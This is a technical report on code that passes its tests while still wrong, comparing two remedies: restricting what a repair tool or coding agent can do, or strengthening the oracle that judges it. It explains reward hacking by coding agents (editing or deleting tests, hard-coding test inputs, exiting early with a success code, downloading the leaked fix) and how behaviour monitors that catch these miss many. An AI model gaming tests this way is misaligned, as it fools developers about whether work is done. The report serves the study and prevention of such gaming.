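# Restricting the search space or strengthening the oracle: two responses to code that games its tests

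## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Automated program repair tools try to fix bugs without a programmer's help. Most of them check a fix by running a test suite, which is a set of inputs with expected results. Developers of language models also use tests in training, rewarding a model when its code passes. Tests take little compute to run and give a definite result, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. Automated searches for passing programs often end with a program like this.

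Researchers and developers respond in two ways. They restrict what the process may produce, see or do, or they strengthen the check so that it covers more or judges more accurately. Both approaches have drawbacks, which even a one-line bug can show.

Suppose a function f(a, b) should return the larger of its two arguments, but the programmer wrote only `return a`. The test suite has two tests, f(1,2)=2 and f(5,3)=5. The faulty function passes the second but fails the first, returning 1. A correct repair is `if a < b return b, else return a`. But `if a == 1 return 2, else return a` also passes both tests, although it returns 3 instead of 7 for f(3,7).

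### How a repair tool arrives at the wrong patch

A patch is a change to a program's code. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow of a repair tool in three phases. Fault localisation identifies the suspect lines, patch generation produces candidate edits to them, and patch validation runs the tests and discards every candidate that fails. Researchers call this workflow generate-and-validate.

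GenProg, an early and much-studied tool for programs in C, illustrates these phases. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) explains that GenProg looks for places to edit among the program elements that run only on failing tests, or on both failing and passing tests. It then makes a population of random patches, which delete code at those places or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program. The copying assumes that programs repeat themselves, so logic that is wrong in one place is probably right in another. GenProg scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes, and the score influences which patches survive into the next round. It recombines and mutates the survivors until a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

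The function f has only one suspect line, but a tool that can write new conditions from variables and constants will try many edits to it, and a good number of them pass the tests. `if b == 2 return 2` passes, and so does `if a < 4 return b`, which gives the wrong answer for f(3,1). These edits get the same full score as the correct repair, so which one the tool returns depends on the order in which it tries them.

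An optimizer's search space is the set of programs, edits or actions it can reach, and every tool has a limited one. GenProg could produce the `a == 1` patch only if that code already appeared elsewhere in the program. The oracle is whatever decides whether to accept a result. It can be a test suite, a check for crashes, a judge model (a language model that assesses the output) or a person. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), some systems use similarity to a reference patch where running the code gives little information, as in the repair of security vulnerabilities.

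Nearly all of these oracles are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what is wanted, as "passes the tests" is for "is correct". Yu (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, explains that a test suite specifies a program by input and output, which typically leaves much of the expected behaviour open. Some tests do not even check the output. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that some acceptance tests behind earlier repair results checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error". Such a test would accept the function f with no repair at all, since returning 1 instead of 2 does not make the program exit with an error.

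The same paper is the reference point for the term "plausible", which Qi and colleagues use for a patch that produces correct outputs for all inputs in the test suite. They call a patch "correct" only if it removes the defect. "Plausible" suggests credibility that the `a == 1` patch lacks, so this report uses "passing patch" for any change that passes every test used to check it, whether or not it is right. A correct patch does what the programmer intended on all relevant inputs. Researchers who need to label thousands of patches often use a narrower definition. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call a patch correct if it is semantically equivalent to the developer's. The developer's patch then serves as another proxy for what the programmer intended, though usually a good one.

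The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where it describes a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data. Smith and colleagues applied it to patches, treating the tests that guide the repair as training data and a separate suite as held-out data. In their definition, a patch overfits when it passes the guiding tests but fails on the held-out ones. Later work, such as *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), credits them with the point that overfitting patches can fail on held-out tests. The `a == 1` patch overfits by this definition because it fails f(3,7)=7, a test kept from the tool.

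### From searching to training

In reinforcement learning, a model (also called the policy) makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a score, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build such tasks for coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands. The developers take a past bug and its fix from a public repository and set the code back to its state before the fix. The agent gets that code and a description of the problem. When it has finished, the system runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the result is the reward.

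Language-model coding agents closely resemble older program repair tools. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, trace a line from GenProg to these agents. They classify the agents using a pipeline that includes issue localisation, patch generation and patch verification, much like that of the older tools. They also note that a classic repair benchmark such as Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, supplies the tests that expose each bug, whereas SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, gives the agent the issue text but no such test.

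Program repair and training also differ in what they keep. A repair tool that tries a thousand edits to the function f discards the ones that fail and returns one that passes. If it returns a bad patch, the damage is limited to that patch, which a developer may still catch in review, and the tool starts on the next bug unchanged. Training keeps no patches but changes the model.

The arithmetic of a common training method makes this concrete. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each attempt with the group. An attempt's advantage is

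(r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, μ the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes that kind of attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Take eight attempts at the function f: two write the correct repair, four write the `a == 1` patch, and two leave the function as it was. The reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

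| Attempt | Number in the group | Advantage with the two original tests | Advantage after adding f(3,7)=7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | 2 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| `a == 1` patch | 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Function unchanged | 2 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

With the original tests, training reinforces each wrong patch as strongly as each correct one. Since there are twice as many wrong patches, the habit of writing them is reinforced more, and the next group will probably contain more of them. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that once a policy finds a shortcut that earns more reward than solving the problem, GRPO amplifies the shortcut. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of its own models, similarly warns that training can reinforce such behaviour and raise scores without improving performance on the task.

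This is called reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward without accomplishing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines it exactly in a small environment built on an arithmetic puzzle. A proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. A true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the arithmetic is correct. An attempt is a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

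Their results also show two ways a trained policy differs from a search. Of eight models that they put straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the rest got better at the puzzle itself. Training can amplify only what a model sometimes does, so an exploitable test does not lead every model to cheat. However, models that had learned to cheat on the puzzle went on to cheat on ordinary programming problems from other benchmarks, whereas GenProg's bad patches had no comparable effect on the programs it repaired next.

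Khalifa and colleagues found the same hazard in a step that looks much more like generate-and-validate. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions, keeping only those that pass, as a repair tool does when it validates patches. In this case, about 1.2% of the kept solutions were cheats, because the filter relied on the same proxy that the cheats satisfied. The next model then learned from those cheats.

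An agent also has a wider search space than a repair tool such as GenProg, which edits only the program. An agent with a command line may be able to open the test file and change f(1,2)=2 to f(1,2)=1 so that the faulty function passes. Gui's list of known hacks includes modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Agents can also find the published fix in the repository's later history or on the internet. *MiMo-V2.6* calls this solution leakage and describes it as a recurring problem in repair tasks.

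Leakage is unusual because the code may be correct. An agent that downloads `if a < b return b, else return a` has a correct patch, but got it in a way that the developers did not want to reward. Overfitting and reward hacking therefore overlap but are not the same. The `a == 1` patch is an example of both when a model writes it, while the downloaded fix is reward hacking without overfitting.

### Restricting and strengthening, on one function

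The developer could restrict the repair tool by forbidding constants in conditions. This removes the `a == 1` patch without requiring a new test, and keeps the correct repair, which compares a with b. But the rule also blocks some correct repairs, such as adding `if b == 0` to a function that divides a by b and crashes when b is 0. It also leaves some wrong patches in place. For example, `if a < b return a + a, else return a` has no constants, passes both tests, and returns 6 on f(3,7).

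To strengthen the oracle, the developer could add the test f(3,7)=7, which rules out both the `a == 1` patch and the `a + a` patch without excluding a correct repair of any bug. But someone has to know that 7 is right. That is trivial for this function but often hard for a large program, where a machine can generate thousands of new inputs without the correct outputs. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring only that the program not crash on a generated input. The `a == 1` patch would pass that check, since it returns 3 without crashing. Even with the added test, the incorrect patch `if a == 1 return 2, if a == 3 return 7, else return a` passes all three tests.

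A test with a wrong expected value would be worse than no test, because it would reject the correct repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sensibly counts a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. The test f(3,7)=7 meets both conditions. Of the tests that language models wrote for that audit, 61.9% failed on the reference fix.

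### The same two responses for language-model agents

A developer can restrict the form of an agent's output, for instance by accepting an edit to one function and nothing else. The developer can also restrict what the agent can read, edit or reach by making the test files read-only, stripping later commits from the repository, or switching off the network. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reports cleaning the repository history in general and switching off the network for tasks that do not need it.

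Penalties and data filters are softer restrictions that make the unwanted behaviour rare but still possible. Lu and colleagues change the reward from r to r × (1 − M), where M is 1 if a detector flags the attempt and 0 if not. A detector that flags constants in conditions would give the four `a == 1` attempts in the table a reward of 0, and the advantages would be the same as with the added test. On the division bug, it would give the correct repairs 0 too. A filter leaves flagged attempts out of the update, or drops the whole task, so training neither encourages nor discourages the behaviour. Both methods depend on the detector and need some correct attempts in the group, because if every attempt scores 0 there is no difference to learn from.

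Strengthening the oracle can mean adding tests or improving them, for example by comparing the actual output instead of checking only the exit code. It can also mean using held-out tests, which the optimizer neither sees nor gets feedback from, or judges that read the code. A judge model with a fair idea of what the function is for can reject the `a == 1` patch because the constant doesn't belong there, even if no one supplies the value of f(3,7).

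Published categories do not always separate restricting the search space from strengthening the oracle. Lu and colleagues sort interventions by whether they act on the reward, the training data, or the agent's environment. Their own method repairs the environment, and its repairs include both making test files read-only, which restricts access, and adding tests for boundary cases, which strengthens the oracle. When a system mixes the two responses, each part can be classified by whether it changes what the optimizer can do or what the oracle accepts.

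Hiding existing tests from the agent limits its access to information but does not strengthen the oracle. If a developer hides f(1,2)=2 and f(5,3)=5, the `a == 1` patch would still pass, but the agent lacks the values it would need to write it. Adding f(3,7)=7 as a hidden test does strengthen the oracle, because the patch now fails. Many training environments both hide existing tests and add new ones. Their hidden tests are not strictly held out, however, because the agent learns a little about them from the reward on every attempt.

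Behaviour monitors are harder to classify as one response or the other. They check an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of only its final code. The one that the Qwen Team describes logs commands, network access, operations on the repository's history and the files that the agent opened or edited. It lowers the reward when any of these match a list of suspect patterns, such as searching for the original fix. Such a monitor works as an oracle with more information than a test suite. No test could reject the downloaded repair of the function f, because that repair is right on every input. But the monitor also restricts the search, since it makes a class of behaviour rare whether or not the resulting code is correct.

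For that reason, this report treats the monitor as a separate category that belongs partly to both responses. Like an oracle, a monitor can misjudge what it checks, and it often does. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on records of agents at work, some with hacks and some without. The best model available for the study in January 2026 reached 63% on a score that counts both missed hacks and false alarms. Like a restriction, a monitor can also penalize legitimate work. An agent that looks up an upstream change for an honest reason and then writes a correct repair can still lose its reward.

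## What mathematical arguments say about each response

Forbidding constants and adding the test f(3,7)=7 each ruled out the `a == 1` patch for the function f. Nobody can list the candidate patches for a real program by hand. We can still work out mathematically how the odds of getting a correct patch depend on the size of the search space and the strength of the tests, but only under assumptions that real tools and models partly meet.

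### Counting the candidates that pass

Suppose a search space holds c correct patches and w wrong ones that pass every test. A tool tries the candidates in random order and returns the first that passes. Failing candidates make no difference, because the tool discards them, and each of the c + w passing candidates is equally likely to come first. The returned patch is therefore correct with probability

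c / (c + w).

In an invented example, one correct patch and 500 wrong ones pass the tests. A developer could write tests that reject 99% of the wrong patches, or cut the search space to a fifth. Suppose the cut also leaves a fifth of the wrong patches and keeps the correct one with probability 0.8.

| Developer's change | Wrong patches that still pass | Chance that the correct patch is in the space | Chance that the tool returns it |
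|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1 | 1/501, about 0.2% |
| Stronger tests | 5 | 1 | 1/6, about 17% |
| Smaller space | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8/101, about 0.8% |
| Both | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8/2 = 40% |

The tests look far better than the cut here mostly because the example has them remove 99% of the wrong patches, while the cut removes only 80%. A cut that removed 99% and always kept the correct patch would do exactly as well as the tests. The more general difference is that a cut can remove the correct patch, and no test can bring it back. After this cut, tests can therefore lead to the correct patch in at most 80% of cases. Better tests still help in the other 20%, because a tool with no correct patch to find will then more often return nothing instead of a wrong patch.

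The same formula shows when cutting the search space helps. With 500 wrong patches, cutting the space to a fifth of its size helps if the correct patch survives with a probability above 101/501, or about 20%. With five wrong patches, the threshold rises to 2/6, or a third. With none left, the cut can only do harm. A crude restriction that helps when the tests are weak can therefore do harm when they are strong.

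All of this assumes that candidates are tried in random order and that the tests accept the correct patch, since one wrong expected value would make c zero. A language model does not try candidates in random order, because it writes some programs much more often than others. The formula still holds if c is the probability that one attempt is correct and w is the probability that it is wrong but passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ratio for models that keep writing solutions until one passes. They accepted solutions using the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and then checked whether the accepted solutions were right using much larger hidden test suites.

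A larger share of the weaker models' passing solutions were wrong. More attempts raise the chance of getting a passing solution but don't change the probability that a passing solution is correct. If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing solutions, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. The models date from 2024, and a few tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the gap, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

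Stroebl and colleagues also scored a correct solution 1 and finding nothing 0, with a penalty of between 0 and 8 for a wrong solution that passed. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero. A model's odds on any single problem don't change between attempts, so stopping early helps because of the mix of problems. Easy problems produce a passing solution within a few attempts. The problems that remain are the hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. Limiting attempts therefore restricts the search while losing few correct answers.

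*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the counting argument. It studies program synthesis, in which a tool must write an expression that meets a logical specification, using only the operations in a given grammar. The paper's "potential for overfitting", which is w in the model above, is the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples so far but violate the specification. The theorem is that removing expressions from the grammar never increases w.

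The theorem does not cover c, and in practice a small grammar often has no correct expression. Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars, each larger than the last. As the grammar grew, the number of failures first fell, because more problems became solvable, and then rose. On one problem, the smallest grammar, which could compare numbers only for equality, gave no solution. With "greater than" and "less than" added, the tool solved it in 0.32 seconds and 19 rounds. In each round, the tool proposed an expression and a checker either proved it correct or returned a counterexample. With the largest grammar, the same problem took 68 seconds and 88 rounds.

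Their remedy is to run copies of the tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and take the first solution. This avoids guessing the right restriction, but it depends on a checker that never accepts a wrong expression. If a test suite did the checking, any of the copies could finish first with a wrong patch.

### How many tests a search space needs

The counting model takes the number of wrong patches that pass the tests as given. Learning theory can estimate how many tests are needed to eliminate them. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* proves a bound for a learner that returns any hypothesis that fits a random sample, and the proof also applies to a tool that returns any patch that passes a random set of tests.

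Let H be the set of candidates, fixed before anyone draws the tests, and let e be the error rate that the developer will tolerate. A candidate is bad if it gives wrong results on more than a fraction e of the inputs that the program meets in use. A bad candidate passes one randomly drawn test with a probability of at most 1 − e. It passes m independent tests with a probability of at most (1 − e)^m, which is no more than exp(−em). Since H has at most |H| bad candidates, the chance that any of them passes all m tests is at most |H| × exp(−em). If d is the chance of failure that the developer will accept, then it is enough to have

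m = (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

tests. With e and d both at 0.05, a tool that chooses among 20,000 candidates needs 258 tests, and one that chooses among 500,000 needs 323. Shrinking the space 25-fold saves only 65 tests, because its size enters the formula through a logarithm. The error rate matters much more, since halving e doubles the number of tests.

In this theory, a restriction helps a lot when it shortens the description of a patch, and little when it only removes some fraction of patches that are all about as long. If a model may write any patch of 25 characters, at eight bits each, there are 2^200 candidates and the formula gives 2,833 tests. Limiting the model to a menu of 20,000 prepared edits would reduce this to 258. The chapter makes the same point about learners, which need fewer examples if they find short hypotheses. It also describes the opposite extreme, a hypothesis that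 stores every example in a table and gives an arbitrary answer for anything else, so it always fits the sample but predicts nothing. The patch `if a == 1 return 2, if a == 3 return 7, else return a` is the beginning of such a table.

Padhi and colleagues prove that if a grammar can express every function from inputs to outputs, then for any learner there is some problem that the learner cannot solve without an example for every input. A grammar that expresses exactly one function needs no examples, but it cannot solve any problem that has a different answer.

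The bound also doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct. Suppose f receives whole numbers from 1 to 100, with all 10,000 pairs equally likely. The `a == 1` patch is wrong on 4,950 of them, as many as the unrepaired function, and would pass ten random tests only about once in a thousand tries. A patch that returns the larger number, except when b is 7, where it always returns a, is wrong on just six pairs. It therefore does not qualify as bad under the bound, and 258 random tests would miss the error about 86% of the time. That may be acceptable in a photo filter, but not in code that checks passwords, where an attacker would look for the inputs that fail.

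The proof also requires tests drawn at random from the inputs the program will meet. Programmers choose their own cases, which often resemble one another, so 258 of their tests may cover far less than 258 random ones.

Feedback from the tests can also invalidate the bound, because the step from 1 − e to (1 − e)^m requires the candidate to be independent of the tests. The bound still holds for a tool that works through a list written in advance, even if the tool sees every result, because the bound covers every candidate in H. But a tool that reads f(1,2)=2 and copies the 1 and the 2 into its patch builds the candidate from the sample, as does a model that training has rewarded thousands of times on the same tests. For the bound to hold in these cases, H would have to include everything that the tool or model might have written in response to any tests, which is closer to the 2^200 case than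 to the 20,000 one. Scoring the final patch on tests that had no influence on it restores independence for that one patch.

### When raising the proxy can lower the true reward

Counting arguments and learning theory both describe choosing a single program. Training instead changes a policy step by step, and a step that raises the proxy reward may make the policy worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when this is possible.

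Write J₁(π) for the average total reward of a policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) for its average under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so a proxy may rate two policies equally when their true rewards differ, as long as it never reverses their order.

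For example, suppose policy A always writes the correct repair to the function f, B always writes the `a == 1` patch, and C leaves f unchanged. If the true reward is 1 for a correct function and 0 otherwise, the three policies earn 1, 0 and 0. With the original two tests as the proxy, they earn 1, 1 and 0. A and B tie under the proxy, B and C tie under the true reward, and both rewards rank A above C. No pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders, so the rewards are unhackable relative to these three policies, even though B is always wrong and gets the maximum proxy reward.

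Language models choose their output partly at random, however, so training can also produce policies that mix behaviors. A policy that writes the correct repair 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing averages 0.6 on both rewards. Switching from this policy to B raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable once mixtures are allowed.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, so small adjustments to those frequencies can raise one reward while lowering the other wherever the two do not fully agree. Excluding policies that do badly on the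 proxy or requiring policies to be nearly deterministic does not help, because both restricted sets still allow small adjustments in every direction.

However, if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, developers who optimize rewards must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization.

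The theorem gives limited support for restriction because it shows only that some safe proxy exists, and the developer's test suite may not be safe. Suppose a wrong patch does more harm than an obvious bug, because reviewers see that the tests pass and stop looking, so B's true reward is −1. Moving from C to B then raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 0 to −1, so the rewards are hackable even without mixtures. To find a safe proxy, the developer would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies, and with that knowledge would have little need for a proxy.

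Restricting the search space protects the developer in this example because it removes B. If only A, C and mixtures of them remain, the two tests rank every policy in the same order as the true reward. Adding the test f(3,7)=7 makes B fail, which works as well if a wrong patch is worth 0 but does not fully work if it is worth −1. The tests then give 0 both to B and to doing nothing, because a pass/fail reward scores harmless and damaging failures the same. An even mixture of A and B earns 0.5 on the proxy and 0 in truth, while a policy that writes the correct repair 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.4 on both. Training would therefore reward a move from the second policy to the first, even though the first writes a damaging patch half the time.

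Skalse and colleagues also use a cleaning robot to show how much a proxy can safely leave out. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable over the robot's eight possible choices. One that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, the total value of everything left out must not exceed the value of any single thing included. Test suites leave out most of a program's behaviour, so few could meet this condition.

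How worrying this is depends on how much weight one gives a very strict definition. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The puzzle experiments of Khalifa and colleagues fit this, since reinforcement learning alone taught only a minority of their models to cheat. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is more critical, calling a definition "clearly too restrictive" if only a rescaled copy of the true reward is safe under it.

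Skalse and colleagues suggest loosening the definition by ignoring reversals that lower the true reward by less than some threshold. Another way is to weight each reversal by how likely training is to reach it. A third is to use a much smaller set of policies. The proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses just two, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. Unhackability over that set means only that if the new policy scores higher than the reference under the repaired reward, it is no worse under the true reward. This is a weak guarantee, but it may be the one that matters to a developer deciding whether to replace one model with another.

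### What no oracle can decide

Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, rules out a general oracle that could replace proxies by determining whether any given patch is correct. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

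For any program Q, we can write a version of f that first runs Q and then returns the larger argument. This version is correct if Q eventually stops, and never returns anything if Q runs forever. An algorithm that could judge the correctness of every version of f could also determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no algorithm can judge every version of f.

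*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2026) builds on this theorem. Al-Bataineh argues that overfitting follows from undecidability, whereas researchers usually blame weak tests or poor search. Because no complete oracle can exist, every test suite, static analysis or learned model used as an oracle is partial, and some wrong patches can get through. His example is a small program that should reject inputs of zero or less but returns 0 for them. For positive inputs, it runs a loop that halves even numbers and replaces an odd n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this loop stops for every positive starting number, and the automatic termination prover 2LS returned only "unknown".

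The theorem is sound, but it explains less of the overfitting in practice than Al-Bataineh claims. On whole numbers from 1 to 100, the correctness of f is easily decidable, since a computer can quickly try all 10,000 pairs. The two-test suite accepts the `a == 1` patch because nobody ran the other pairs. His own example includes a test that expects the faulty output, 0, for an input of −5. No algorithm could tell from that test that the programmer wanted a rejection, even if correctness were decidable. Rice's theorem also doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular patch is correct. It rules out only a single method that decides correctness for every program.

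Al-Bataineh does not claim that overfitting cannot be reduced, and he lists cases where a complete check is possible. A tool can try every input if there are finitely many, verify a program up to a fixed bound, or analyse code without loops. He proposes that researchers report the proportion of the input domain that remains unverified alongside the number of bugs fixed. Even when a complete check is possible, trying every input can take too long. If a and b are 32-bit integers, f has 2^64 possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take about 585 years. But f has no loops, so a solver can compare a patch with the specification for all values of a and b at once.

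An oracle may also be useful even if it doesn't always give an answer. Stroebl and colleagues contrast unit tests with proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof but may reject a right one or run out of time. After a false rejection, the search can continue until it finds a correct candidate that the checker accepts. Because the checker never accepts a wrong proof, w is zero in the counting model, and every patch the tool returns is correct, however large the search space. But somebody must first write a formal specification of what the program should do, and most software has none.

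Restricting the search space can make this kind of checking easier. Padhi and colleagues' tools search a fixed grammar, so their checker only has to handle expressions in that grammar. If a developer forbids loops in repairs of f, the search can't find any repair that needs one, but a solver can then check every remaining candidate on all inputs.

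## What early repair tools produced, and what their search spaces contained

Two studies of defects in large C programs, by overlapping groups at MIT, provide real numbers to replace the made-up ones in the example with one correct patch and 500 wrong ones. Qi and colleagues examined the patches that three early repair tools had produced. A year later, Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, gradually enlarged the search spaces of two newer tools and recorded what the tools found at each step.

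Both studies used a benchmark that GenProg's developers had collected from eight open-source programs, including the php and Python interpreters, the image library libtiff and the compression tool gzip. Qi and colleagues count all 105 defects in the benchmark. Long and Rinard count 69, because they leave out 36 that were deliberate changes to a program's behavior rather than bugs. GenProg therefore has correct patches for 2 defects in Qi and colleagues' count and 1 in Long and Rinard's.

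### What the reported repairs did

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that the tool had repaired 55 of the 105 defects, for $8 each. Two related tools followed. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit as GenProg but picks them at random, and its developers reported repairs for all 24 defects they tried, all drawn from GenProg's 55. AE tries to skip candidates equivalent to ones it has already tested, and its developers reported repairs for 54 of the 105.

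Qi and colleagues downloaded the published patches, applied them, recompiled the programs and compared their output on the test inputs with the correct output. They looked at every patch from GenProg and AE, and at the first five per defect from RSRepair.

| Tool | Reported repairs | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch | Passing patches that amount to one deletion |
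|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Of 414 GenProg patches, 304 gave a wrong output for at least one input from the tests they had supposedly passed. All 304 were for libtiff or php. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the exit code was 0, so a patch could pass them without producing correct output.

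The script that runs php's tests is itself a php program, and GenProg's test harness ran it with the patched interpreter, so a patch could break the script that was supposed to check it. If the damaged interpreter crashed with a memory error, or ended the script early with exit code 0, the harness recorded a pass. GenProg was not targeting the harness, but a search that keeps every accepted patch will keep these too. The natural remedy is to run the script with an unpatched interpreter. This is an access limit, because it restricts what a patch can reach without changing any test.

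Qi and colleagues then checked whether the 110 patches that did pass were correct. For each patch they judged wrong, they wrote a test that it fails and the developer's version passes, so anyone can check those verdicts. The "correct" verdicts depend on their own reading of the code, in which they found each patch equivalent in meaning to the developer's. Only five GenProg patches were correct, three for one Python defect and two for one php defect. Of the 11 defects patched in GenProg's first papers, only two had correct patches, both in demonstration programs of under 30 lines.

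Nearly all the passing patches, however complicated they looked, amounted to removing a statement or block, or adding an early return or exit. Usually only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking anything else the suite covered.

The libtiff library had a badly written check for integer overflow that sometimes rejected input it should have accepted. The test suite had a test for that mistake but none with input that the check ought to reject. The generated patches deleted the check, which reopened an old security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to decompress non-zero files or to put integers into an associative array. Some removed the code that frees memory, which stops a crash but causes a memory leak. Qi and colleagues remark that human developers sometimes make that trade deliberately.

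In an earlier experiment, developers answered maintenance questions about a sample of GenProg's patches. The researchers concluded that these patches took less effort to maintain than human-written ones, and that developers answered equally accurately for both. Qi and colleagues found no indication that any of those developers thought the patches were wrong. They add that the result is less surprising given that most of the patches delete code. Human reviewers can also act as an oracle, but this experiment asked them about readability rather than correctness.

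Long and Rinard, who also worked on the first study, built two competitors of GenProg, SPR and Prophet, so a check by other researchers matters. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) provides one. It reimplemented GenProg and a second tool, Kali, for Java and ran them, along with a tool that repairs conditions, on 224 bugs from Defects4J. Manual analysis of 42 passing patches found 8 that were undoubtedly correct, or about one in five, which is higher than the share in the C programs but still low. Only one person judged each patch, and each run stopped at its first passing patch, so it may have missed a correct one later in the search.

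### Rerunning GenProg with stronger tests

Qi and colleagues checked whether weak tests were the only thing keeping GenProg from finding correct patches. They repaired the php harness, made the libtiff scripts compare the image or its metadata with the correct version, and added the tests they had written to expose the wrong patches. They then reran GenProg for every combination of defect and random seed that had produced a wrong patch.

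GenProg's first round produced 13 new passing patches for two defects, all of them wrong. Qi and colleagues then wrote a test for each defect to reject the new patches and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

The first of two proposed explanations is that GenProg's search space contains no correct patch for these defects. GenProg copies whole statements and cannot change the variables or expressions inside them. SPR allows finer edits, and its search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's space. In a separate study of more than 7,000 changes by human developers, only 3–17% could have been made from existing lines of code alone, which is consistent with this explanation.

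The second explanation is that GenProg searches badly. It scores a candidate by the tests it passes, but most of these defects have just one failing test, so no candidate can score between the unrepaired program and a perfect score. Because the score can't distinguish a promising edit from a useless one, the genetic search becomes a random one. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches faster and with fewer trials than GenProg.

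The first explanation probably accounts for more, because neither a better search nor better tests can help if the space contains no correct patch. But the 20 defects are only the ones SPR's space covers, and nobody has shown that GenProg's space lacks a correct patch for the other 85.

The stronger tests were still worth having, because a developer who gets no patch for the libtiff defect is better off than one who installs the patch that removes the overflow check. Long and Rinard note that at most two additional tests per defect eliminated all of GenProg's patches except the five correct ones. One plausible reason so few tests were enough is that GenProg can only reuse code that the program already contains. A tool that can write new conditions and constants might have passed each new test by adding another special case.

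The experiment makes the stronger tests look more effective than they would be in practice, because the people who wrote them had already seen the wrong patches and could get the right outputs from the developers' corrected programs. Anyone repairing a new bug has neither, which is why later researchers tried to generate such tests automatically. The reruns also covered only the runs that had gone wrong, and used the same random seeds, so they cannot show what GenProg would have found with more time or different seeds.

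### Kali, a tool that can only delete

Since most of the passing patches were deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only deletes. Kali edits the 500 most suspect statements in a program. It first tries all the edits that force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, then all those that insert an early return, then all those that remove a statement. It accepts a patch that gives the correct output on every test.

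Kali's search space held fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each defect with a passing patch, while the earlier tools' spaces seem to have held tens of thousands. It usually found its patches in tens of minutes and could search the whole space in under seven hours.

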